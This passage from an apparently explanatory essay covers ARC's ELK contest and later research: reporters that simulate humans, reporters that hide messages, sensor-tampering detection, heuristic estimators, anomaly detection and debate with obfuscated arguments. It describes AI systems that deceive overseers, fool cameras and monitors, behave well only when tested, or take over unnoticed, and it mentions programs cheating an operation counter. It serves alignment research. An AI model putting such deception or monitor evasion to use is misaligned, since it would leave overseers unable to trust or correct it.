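To defeat these versions, the breaker needs a reporter that hides its message in which consistent world it describes. The reporter could use facts that don't affect any other answer, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can leave out questions about the moon. But whenever somebody may have tampered with the camera, the video fits many accounts of what happened, including some with no tampering. The reporter can then choose the account that encodes its message.

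ARC admitted that finding and using such a code may take too much computation. It assumed a case in which this is feasible. That was a substantial new assumption, so entries that forced ARC to make it won prizes. Whether an entry won $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on how much ARC thought it had newly assumed. The better versions may also be more useful in practice than the counterexample suggests, since it assumes only that an efficient code is possible and doesn't show that training would find one.

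ARC's list of winners has 16 people or teams under this family and 13 under the other five winning families together.

### A sequence of reporters

Three winners proposed starting with a simple predictor and strengthening it in small steps. This gives a sequence of predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ with reporters *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ. The builder penalises the change from each reporter to the next, rather than the length of the last reporter.

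In the invented case, a penalty on length picks the human simulator because it needs 5,000 lines and the direct translator needs 8,000. With 100 steps, the translator might grow by about 80 lines in each. For the simplest predictor, translation may be the shortest way to answer questions, which would make *R*₁ honest. At each later step, the reporter can add about 80 lines and remain a translator, or add several thousand and become a simulator. If the steps are small enough, staying honest is always the smaller change.

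The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained early on to be honest will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes only small updates. A counterexample to the sequence of reporters would also be evidence against this view, at least in the worst case.

The breaker describes a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor can compute every cell, or it can follow the objects that the cells form, such as the five-cell glider. There may be no intermediate method. The predictor can change smoothly by computing both forecasts and averaging them, with a weight of 1 per cent on the new one. But the translator doesn't change smoothly, because it needs a whole new part for facts that the predictor represents in the new way. If that part takes 6,000 lines, adding a 5,000-line human simulator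 for these facts is the smaller change.

The resulting reporter translates honestly when the predictor uses the old method and simulates a person when the predictor uses the new one. This hardly matters at first, but the predictor may rely on the new method more and more.

A builder could reply that the predictor will need its own way of converting gliders into cells, for example to simulate an important region in more detail, and that the reporter could borrow it. ARC answered that it already assumes this translation is more complex than either way of predicting. A predictor with a limited budget might then do better by improving the new method until it replaces the old one, without learning to convert between them. ARC's answer is consistent, but it relies on an assumption about how predictors improve. Researchers can at least look for sudden changes of this kind in real networks.

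### The other families

The table gives the main remaining ideas that entrants proposed, with ARC's answer to each.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that help another AI predict people | A simulator contains a model of people that the other AI could reuse | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers, but nothing else can reuse its parts |
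| Require answers to change smoothly | A simulator's answer jumps at the point where people stop noticing a trick | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, one added "not" makes the translator's answer jump too |
| Show the reporter only some of the predictor's internal values | The translator and simulator need different ones | A reporter that picks its own values may need fewer to learn what people will believe; a fixed set may miss the facts; a random set that is enough for translation may also be enough for simulation |
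| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression can remove the details needed to guess what people will believe | The best compression may keep only what a human simulator would say |
| Change one answer inside the predictor and check the consequences | Only the translator's answers correspond to real causes | The reporter reads the change as a coded instruction and simulates a person who has been told about it |
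| Let the predictor delegate work to an AI that reasons like a human | The predictor gets help only if it describes the situation honestly | The predictor describes an imaginary computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |
| Train on a series of better and better human judges | The series eventually leads to the truth | The reporter copies a judge better than any in training who can still be fooled |
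| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Honesty carries over to the real world | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in poor ones may not carry over |

The smoothness proposal won $20,000, the largest single award of the first round. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The theft has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. This difference between the two reporters is real, but to use it in training, the builder has to define what counts as a small change in the world. The obvious definition is a small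 change in the predictor's internal state, but this fails when one word can reverse what the state means.

Demski won a prize for the proposal about changing an answer inside the predictor. Suppose the reporter says that nobody touched the camera. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses this answer, then reruns the calculations that depend on the change. People then check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The breaker's reporter checks one part of the predictor. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If it has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a message such as "suppose somebody touched the camera" and simulates a person who supposes this. Writing the message may be the smallest change that reverses the answer. If so, the procedure will make that change, and the other answers will still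 make sense.

One entrant objected to the scrambled simulator because known methods for scrambling a program beyond recognition take far too much computation to be practical. In 2017 it took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to scramble a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. An ARC researcher replied that this overhead is a constant factor, while the breaker can make the difference in size between translator and simulator as large as it likes. The entrant accepted that this was enough for the contest but still expected that, in practice, another network would be able to interpret the reporter. They probably both had a point, since the researcher was talking about the worst case and the entrant about trained networks.

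### What ARC got for its money

ARC said it was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be.

The similarity has two possible explanations. There may be only a few natural ideas about ELK, which a newcomer will find within a week or two. That would suggest ARC had explored the area fairly well. Or the entrants may have reached similar ideas because they had all read the same long report, with its diamond example, five penalties and advice about which directions ARC preferred. To test this, a host could give some entrants only the problem and the standard, without the worked rounds, and compare what they send in. This would probably produce more bad entries and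 perhaps a few more unusual ones.

The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* quotes an assessment Xu gave in April 2022, after about nine months' work on ELK. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution that needs only a simple trick. He didn't think anyone had found a basic reason why the problem should be impossible, and he put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The contest presumably contributed to the first conclusion, since its 197 attempts didn't turn up a simple trick. They are weaker evidence than 197 independent attempts would be, because so many were alike.

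### One organisation as host, breaker and judge

ARC wrote the problem and the list of counterexamples, attacked the entries, and decided whether each attack was new enough to earn the entrant a prize. It acknowledged that prizes were at its discretion and that the rules of the game were not fully precise. An entrant could reasonably worry about ARC judging whether its own counterexamples were new.

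This worry came up in practice when several entrants let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, but penalized it for reading many. ARC defeated this with nearly the same counterexample it had used against a penalty in its own report. ARC said the two were not technically the same but had an identical structure. The rules award a prize to a defeated entry only if the counterexample is new. ARC called the case a little ambiguous and mostly avoided the decision, because most of these entries contained other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat.

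Another entrant disputed the outcome in public. Their proposal was to train a model that takes a question *Q* and an answer *A* and generates the predictor's internal state *z*. To answer a new question, one checks which answer makes the actual state most likely:

P(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ P(*A* | *Q*) · P(*z* | *Q*, *A*)

The entrant argued that training would favour honesty because the simplest generator is an honest one. Given the answer "a diamond", it produces the state that represents a diamond, while a dishonest generator has to work out every situation in which a person would say "a diamond". The proposal had received an honourable mention, and the entrant could see no counterexample to it on ARC's list.

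An ARC researcher first grouped the proposal with reporters that are useful to another AI, then wrote that they might have misunderstood it and asked for a precise description. The researcher later realised they had been looking at the entrant's second submission throughout and hadn't noticed that the fifth was very similar. They agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than the versions defeated by hidden messages, and sketched a different counterexample, which they said was not yet a formal description. The exchange shows that an entry could get the wrong refutation, though it doesn't show that the proposal works. In this case the mistake came to light only because the entrant kept arguing.

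ARC admitted in general terms that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, used slightly different standards in the first and second halves of the contest, and no doubt made mistakes that it wouldn't have time to correct. The published figures are consistent with some change in standards. The 30 proposals in the first round earned an average of about $2,300, while the other 167 averaged about $1,200. But the later entries may also have been weaker or faced more published counterexamples.

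I would not conclude that the contest was unfair.

ARC gave money to more than a quarter of the proposals. Its decisions about who got paid didn't affect whether a refutation was sound, since anyone can check a counterexample. ARC's role as judge is a bigger problem when the counterexample is vague. For instance, ARC wasn't sure that its answer to the compression proposal was computationally feasible, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement there. They also can't check most of the decisions, because ARC did not publish all the entries.

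Anyone running a similar contest could fix much of this cheaply. Entrants could agree to publication when they submit, and the host could send each of them a sentence naming the counterexample that defeated their entry. Two judges could score some of the entries separately and publish how often they agreed. The host could also pay outsiders to break the winning entries, so that judges don't also have to act as breakers and people who are better at criticism can take part.

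### Proposals about sensors

Some outsiders preferred to work on the cameras, which ARC had mostly set aside. Maxwell, one of the four people paid for earlier proposals, suggested training the predictor on cameras in random positions, with six extra inputs describing where the camera is and which way it points. If training goes well, people can ask what a camera would show from any position, even one where there is no camera. He then extended the idea to sensors that exist only as verbal descriptions, up to a sensor that measures whether the diamond is present. He acknowledged that this might only move the problem elsewhere.

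Christiano argued that a model may not behave well when someone asks about a sensor it knows doesn't exist. If the sensors have to be real, the owner is again installing more cameras and hoping that nobody can fool all of them.

Another researcher dropped the reporter and tried only to detect tampering. The planner's goal excludes some hidden sensors. The planner chooses actions *A* to maximise the expected value of *u*(Obs), where Obs contains only the ordinary sensors' readings, so fooling the hidden sensors does not increase that value. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on the ordinary cameras and an empty pedestal on the hidden ones, somebody will tamper with the ordinary cameras.

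Critics found two weaknesses in the check. First, a screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras fools both, even if the planner only needed to fool one. Second, if the designers change the system every time the hidden sensors raise an alarm, they will eventually select a system that doesn't set them off, so one critic wanted to use the check once and then start the design over. An outside thief is a harder case, because a thief wants to fool every sensor. If the thief doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, the fake picture will lack it. But a thief who can run the predictor can look up its forecast and do the opposite, and the researcher thought the problem might then be unsolvable even in principle.

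These proposals don't solve ELK as ARC stated it, but a company with a real vault could use some of them now. The contest mostly wasn't designed for practical answers like these.

### Explaining the game to more people

The ELK report is long and dense, and other people soon wrote easier versions. One retold the problem as a fable about King Croesus, whose gold is guarded by a three-headed dog. The first head predicts what will happen in the cave, the second answers the king's questions, and the third learns what pleases him. The dog works for cookies and has no wish to deceive anyone, which makes clear that the human simulator doesn't depend on malice.

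*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, published in July 2022, uses the example of a Chinese translator to explain the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. If you suspect the translator is making things up, you can play a recording in Japanese and see whether the "translation" is just as fluent. The essay also quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects an AI's abilities to increase suddenly at some point, and its concepts to change with them. A reporter that had worked until then might stop understanding the AI just when people needed it most. If the reporter's own abilities increased just as suddenly, people would also need a way to keep the reporter honest.

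The same essay's simplified account of the compression proposal differs from ARC's. The essay describes a test in which a known human simulator tries to answer questions from the compressed state, whereas in ARC's version the other model tries to reconstruct what the cameras show. A reader relying on the essay could easily attack the wrong version.

The format also reached people with no connection to the original contest. Prometheus Science Bowl's *What is ELK?* invites readers to explore new training strategies and develop new counterexamples as a group. This also gives outsiders the breaker's role, which ARC had mostly kept for itself.

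### How much work it took

Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours, much of it away from a computer. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had talked to Christiano about AI for years and had asked many questions about a draft of the report. He didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment. He wanted to understand the problem well enough to see why it is hard, and he felt he had done that.

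Cotra, who co-wrote the report, guessed that someone in her position would need about 10 hours to read it and another 10 to develop an idea, with a 50 per cent chance of winning $5,000. That is an expected $125 an hour. A typical entrant had worse odds, since only about one proposal in six won. A manager at a non-profit, who had some experience with machine learning but none with safety research, took a week off to try. They came up with a proposal that dealt with the penalties in the report but failed on a very similar counterexample, and thought they learned most in the first three days.

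An ARC employee said that someone with a technical degree who produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours might be a good fit for alignment research, but that failing to produce one in that time was not a reason to give up. Some people still seem to have been too cautious. A machine-learning engineer with seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours, assumed they had misunderstood the problem, and hesitated to waste ARC's time. ARC asked to see the strategies.

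### What happened to the newcomers

A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley later reviewed the report's effect on them and the people around them. The reviewer most valued seeing the builder–breaker method in use. Having to explain why a training strategy might produce a human simulator taught them more about the difficulty of alignment than reading general statements had. In January and February 2022, people also discussed their ELK strategies over meals and held weekend retreats about the problem. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK.

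They saw disadvantages too. So much attention to one problem may have left less room for independent thinking, and many newcomers didn't know how ELK fitted into a larger plan. These newcomers asked whether solving ELK would solve alignment, where the predictor would come from, and whether the reporter would itself have to be dangerously capable. Another reviewer praised the report but gave up after a few pages and recommended starting with Christiano's *My research methodology*. A contest host who wants newcomers should probably write a page answering their questions before announcing prizes.

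There is much less evidence that the contest brought people into alignment work. The reviewer described a friend who came to Berkeley to work on ELK with them, stayed, and became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic. The reviewer believed that ELK had sped this up considerably, but couldn't say whether the friend would have come anyway. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 in the first round, later worked at ARC, but this doesn't show that the contest caused the move.

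Some winners were not newcomers. Mary Phuong had commented on Shlegeris's discussion of worst-case thinking in 2021, and Carl Shulman had discussed the ELK report with its authors before it came out. ARC's list of winners doesn't include their occupations, and it was published too soon after the contest to show what they did next.

Because the judging was inconsistent, luck partly determined which entrants close to the prize threshold won. One could therefore compare the later careers of people who narrowly won with those of people who narrowly missed. A difference would suggest that the prize itself affected their careers. The comparison would not measure the effect of spending 30 hours on the problem, because both groups had done that.

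## Turning counterexamples into theorems

By spring 2022 the ELK game no longer produced many surprises, and nobody had solved the problem or shown it to be unsolvable. When informal rounds reach this point, researchers can try to state the remaining difficulty precisely enough to prove something about it. ARC has tried this since 2022 with the question of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. Other researchers did it with a counterexample to AI debate, a proposal for supervising systems whose work people can't check directly.

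### What ARC had at the end of 2022

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) forecast that by the end of 2022 it would either have made significant progress on ELK or have a clear view of the difficulty. By then it had neither a method that survived the breaker nor a test case that defeated every method, but it did have a new plan, which Christiano described informally in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022.

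Under the plan, researchers collect many cases in which they are confident that the diamond is safe, and look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in those cases. They then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. Normally the predictor forecasts a diamond because it represents one on the pedestal. If it forecasts a diamond because a thief has hacked the camera, the usual explanation doesn't apply, and the case counts as an anomaly. The plan doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones, and it has no reporter that could turn out to be a human simulator. Daniel Filan, interviewing Mark Xu about the plan in 2023, presented it as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

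A breaker would attack the word "explanation", because if "the camera always shows a diamond" counts as one, it also covers the case where the diamond has been stolen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore needed a definition, and in the same month it released a paper on part of that problem. It called the paper's open question "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

This makes the forecast hard to score. ARC had a new approach and a better understanding of what it was missing, which is some progress. A strict judge would still say the forecast failed, because the plan relied on a concept that nobody could define.

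### Estimates that assume independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for something weaker than a proof but better than a collection of observations. Mathematicians already reason like this about questions they can't settle. If they know how often *A* and *B* each happen, but nothing about how the two are related, they multiply the probabilities to estimate how often both happen. They revise the estimate if they find a connection.

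The paper's main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A quarter of the numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, and if you add 2 to each number, a quarter of the results are prime too. If these events were independent, both would happen for 1/4 × 1/4 of the numbers, which gives 6.25 pairs. But they are connected in several ways.

| Connection noticed | Effect | Estimated pairs |
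|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 6.25 |
| A prime above 2 is odd, so adding 2 gives another odd number | × 2 | 12.5 |
| A prime above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so adding 2 gives a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time | × 3/4 | 9.4 |
| The same reasoning for 5, 7 and all larger primes | × 0.88 | 8.3 |

The true number is 8. Over long ranges, the known corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30 per cent, but without a proof nobody can rule out another connection that changes the estimate completely.

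That does happen with primes that differ by 1. The same starting assumption predicts 6.5 such pairs up to 100, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Over all numbers, the assumption predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1. That probability accounts for chance but not for a connection that everyone has missed.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that can reason like this about any mathematical quantity. They call it a *heuristic estimator* and write it as Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). It takes a quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at the value of *X*. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof before it can confirm anything, a heuristic estimator always returns an answer, and a new argument can change that answer. The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the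 estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and could state two of them only informally.

With a formal target, a round of the game can be very short. Suppose a builder proposes an estimator that returns the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. The breaker picks two quantities *A* and *B*, each either 0 or 1, that are too complicated to prove anything else about. Exactly one of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each of them at ½, which adds up to 2, so the counterexample works without anyone having to judge whether it is plausible.

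The list does not require a valid argument to always improve the estimate, because some make it worse. In the twin primes example, noticing that both numbers must be odd moved the estimate from 6.25 to 12.5, further from the true value of 8. Someone could therefore mislead an estimator by choosing which valid arguments to supply. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search by treating each argument as an observer and requiring an estimate that would seem reasonable to all of them.

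The paper gives researchers a more precise question than "what is an explanation?", but they haven't answered it yet, and the paper by itself settles nothing about ELK. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, with a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks one, finding explanations would become a search problem that a computer could work on, because each candidate's score would be easy to compute.

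### A conjecture ARC could lose

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) maps the Alignment Research Center's projects in a diagram. The problem at the top is designing AI systems that try to do what their operators want. An arrow between two problems means that solving one should help to solve the other. Some problems require solving every subproblem below them, while for others any one is enough. The route to ELK depends on explanations of neural networks, so it fails if such explanations don't exist.

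ARC thinks they exist because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but if 3 made up 11 per cent of them, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

In 2023 ARC wrote a version of this principle that somebody could in theory refute. *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it for reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. Let *C* be such a circuit on 3*n* bits, and let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros has an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program *V*, which reads the circuit and a piece of advice π, such that:

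- for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short π makes *V* accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π does.

("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the circuit.)

A circuit without structure would have the property only by a huge coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random rearrangement sends each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. On average, about 1,024 of these inputs would do so, and the chance that none would is about e^−1,024, or 1 in 10^445. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the ten final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every other circuit with the property also has a reason that fits into a short π.

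ARC tried two earlier versions of the statement. The first used circuits with one output bit and took "the output is always 1" as the coincidence. This failed because many random circuits have constant outputs, and because *V* could try a few inputs without needing an explanation. The second used circuits that turn 2*n* bits into *n* and never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer works for these, but random circuits still behave too differently from random functions. Reversible circuits appear to avoid both problems. ARC says it would revise the statement again if somebody found another trivial way to satisfy it.

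The conjecture uses 99 per cent because at 100 per cent it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous claim about short proofs that most theorists believe is false. The weaker version lets *V* make mistakes. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and has no other visible structure has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property by luck. Since *V* has to accept the circuits that have it, it will also accept some that don't. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, by an outsider, shows that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies one in which *V* is wrong on an arbitrarily small share of random circuits.

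ARC's belief in its agenda depends partly on this conjecture, and ARC says a refutation might lead it to change direction. It also expects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the usual axioms, even if it is true. Jacob Hilton of ARC said that ARC would have to drop the current wording if random circuits turned out to have the property often, since the property would then be no coincidence.

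Even if the conjecture is true, we may be unable to find the explanations, and an explanation of the predictor's forecast might not distinguish a real diamond from a fake.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi accepts that the principle may hold in mathematics. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he worries more about facts that a network has learned from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and studying the network won't reveal why he did. ARC therefore has to treat some behaviour as a brute fact about the data. But if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it accepts without explanation the behaviour it wanted to check.

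In early 2025 ARC hoped that a well-designed scoring rule would direct the search to the facts that matter. Matolcsi thought the search could easily waste its compute. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A rule that rewards deeper explanations would make the search rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it found any deception.

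He also describes a problem that applies to the SmartVault. We often explain events by people's goals. For example, a shop has food because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. One could likewise explain the camera's picture by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond. That explanation fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that hacks the camera, so a detector that accepted it would never find an anomaly. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which explanations of this kind to allow.

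In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, taking only facts about the outside data as given. ARC had previously been ready to accept without explanation that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. It now wants to calculate from a chess program's structure how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning. The researcher admitted that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. It also means ARC can no longer blame a failed explanation on the data if the system never saw any.

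The researcher's answer about goals was less complete. They agreed that if the vault's AI built another AI to do the job, nobody would know whether the new AI was aligned, and said ARC's methods don't guarantee that it would be. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the changes.

### Competing with sampling

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC's target since 2025 is much easier to test. The aim is to predict a network's average output from its weights at least as well as by sampling (running the network on random inputs).

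The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this might help with safety. Suppose a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a flag is then 10^−18, and measuring it by random sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can measure each separately and multiply the probabilities, which takes about 3 million runs.

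ARC's *matching sampling principle* generalises this. For any kind of network, there should be an estimator that receives the weights and an explanation of similar length, and takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with that many runs.

ARC found a flaw in its first version, which allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. The repaired version gives the network an extra input and requires the estimator to do well on average over random choices of that input. A short explanation can't list the answers for all of those choices.

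The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it must not assume that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose the only available argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 each time. It must then answer 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. The rule matters because sampling can mislead when an AI behaves well whenever people test it, though the answer in this example seems perverse. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a complete mathematical statement.

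The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has partly succeeded for networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm for simple layered networks that tracks how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network. For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm matches the accuracy of sampling in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. They could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error below 30 per cent. However, they often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code.

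The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, because the algorithm ignores some complicated patterns that training makes important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Even then, the owner of the SmartVault would have a problem, because the new estimates address only one of the two weaknesses that *Competing with sampling* identifies in a catastrophe detector. They help when catastrophes are too rare to sample, but a model smarter than the detector may still fool it, and the post mostly leaves that weakness aside. Christiano describes the same limit in a comment on *Returning to ARC*. One could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when an AI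 starts to take over, unless the investigators would miss the takeover too, which is the kind of tampering that ELK was meant to reveal.

### A contest that a computer can score

Once a problem has a numerical target, researchers can let others work on it without judging every idea themselves. The Alignment Research Center did this in 2026 with *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants write an algorithm that estimates the average outputs of random networks within a limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round opened on 18 June with 32 layers, and the total prize money rose to more than $150,000.

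The Alignment Research Center (ARC) encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like. It is holding the contest partly to find out what these models can do. It says that some of its core problems now seem open to "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", and that language models are quickly getting better at such work. Christiano is also recruiting someone to automate as much of ARC's own research as possible.

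The main score removes most of the judging disputes that arose in 2022, but it introduces new weaknesses. ARC warns that programs can cheat its counter of arithmetic operations, for example by changing numbers held in memory, and makes entrants responsible for preventing this. An AI could also find a faster algorithm without helping anyone understand why it works. ARC isn't sure it will learn general lessons from entries written mostly by AI. It therefore offers further prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for ideas that improve understanding, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code". ARC awards these prizes at its own discretion, so it must again judge the entries it most wants to learn from.

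### Debate and the hidden flaw

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. One answers a question that is too hard for the judge, and the other attacks the answer. They keep narrowing the disagreement until the judge can settle it. For example, one AI writes a long program and the other claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges they may disagree only about which version of a library the servers use, which a person can look up. Irving and colleagues proved that this kind of debate lets a limited judge decide very hard problems, but they assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

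Beth Barnes and Christiano described the counterexample in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into steps that are too hard for either debater to check. Suppose there are 100 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false, and a random guess is right 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge sees a sound step and may accept the false conclusion. These *obfuscated arguments* also arose spontaneously in experiments.

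A repair from 2024 makes the debaters write out the whole argument, so they can't hide any of it. But that gives up the main advantage of debate, that people need to look at only one small part of the argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99 per cent, as one would expect if one unknown step is false. Alice can't tell which step it is either, so she can't show that any of his numbers is wrong. If neither of them can find a flaw in the probabilities, Bob wins.

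The theorem has two parts. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break the problem into solvable subclaims in a way that meets a stability condition. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated or unstable, and needs only about as much computation as the prover to do so.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument that depends on all 100 of its steps is unstable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, one of them is always false and the conclusion never follows. An argument that requires only that any 80 of its 100 steps be true is much safer. On average one step is false, so the chance that 21 or more are false, enough to break the argument, is at most 1 in 21, however the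 errors are related.

The formal version also gave breakers something definite to check. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given others), and its main theorem was wrong. The last three authors listed on the current version, dated July 2026, found the mistake and corrected it by using each subclaim's own probability instead. In an informal game, the players might have argued about such a mistake for a long time or never noticed it.

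A breaker can no longer use the obfuscated argument against the theorem, but can still attack its assumptions.

- Some true claims may have only unstable arguments. The protocol rejects these, which is safe but may make the system less useful than one trained without debate.
- The theorem treats human answers to the smallest questions as correct. If the last question is what the camera shows, and somebody has hacked the camera, the judge's answer is no help.
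- The guarantee is about average results over a range of questions. An AI can do well on average and still give a disastrous answer to a rare one.
- The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, and gradient descent may not find them.

Debate therefore doesn't solve ELK. The breaker can reuse the counterexample to honest AI assistants, in which the predictor's knowledge doesn't break down into steps people can follow with reasonable effort. Then Alice has no suitable argument, and the protocol rejects her claim even if the diamond is safe.

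Irving did this work at UK AISI, whose alignment team works in much the same way as the builder and breaker. The Alignment Project's research agenda is a list of ideas for applicants. The ELK report poses a single problem, sets a worst-case standard and goes through failed solutions, but the agenda as a whole doesn't follow that form.

### "You have replaced the real problem"

Researchers may formalise whatever they can and then lose sight of their original goal. ARC started with a problem about a stolen diamond and now runs a contest about untrained networks. AIcrowd describes random networks as a "tractable setting" to start from.

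A commenter on *Returning to ARC* made a more basic version of this objection, arguing that whether an AI is aligned depends on its relation to particular people, on what they meant, and on what happens as a result. The same action can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another. Even a complete account of the AI's computation wouldn't show which details matter to those people. Someone would still have to decide that, which the commenter thought was most of the problem.

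Christiano conceded part of this. ARC is working on computations, for which the question has an exact meaning. It plans to move on to things people can observe, and only then to things with no good definition, such as the diamond itself. Christiano hopes to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in our observations, but called his thoughts on this "far from a complete story".

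ARC's own overview, written by Michael Winer, supports the critics on the most important point. Winer lists three things ARC needs besides good estimators: a way to recognise structure as training creates it, a way to handle real data whose distribution nobody knows, and something to align the AI to. Anomaly detection, the idea of November 2022, is now optional. Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside. Someone outside ARC has started to propose candidate conjectures in *MAD Agenda*.

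The formal work has still been useful. ARC had to write its ideas down precisely to discover that an explanation could contain the answer and that a checker could succeed by trying a few inputs. Christiano also thinks that if the current approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, whereas the informal ELK game could have gone on indefinitely. Replacing a problem is reasonable as long as researchers can say how solving the new one would help with the original and which steps of that argument are missing, as Winer does with unusual candour.

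But the missing steps are the ones about the diamond. Christiano has spent little time on them recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will be the bottleneck. This order makes sense if the later steps turn out to be easier, but so far there is little evidence about whether they will.

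## Testing a worst-case problem on real models

Many machine-learning researchers have told Christiano and colleagues that they are sceptical of theoretical alignment work because it lacks good feedback loops. ELK seems especially open to this complaint because it concerns facts that people can't check, which apparently leaves an experimenter with nothing to compare a model's answers to. Christiano and colleagues started with theory partly because they thought the models of 2021 were too weak to test some of the difficulties directly.

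### What an experiment can settle

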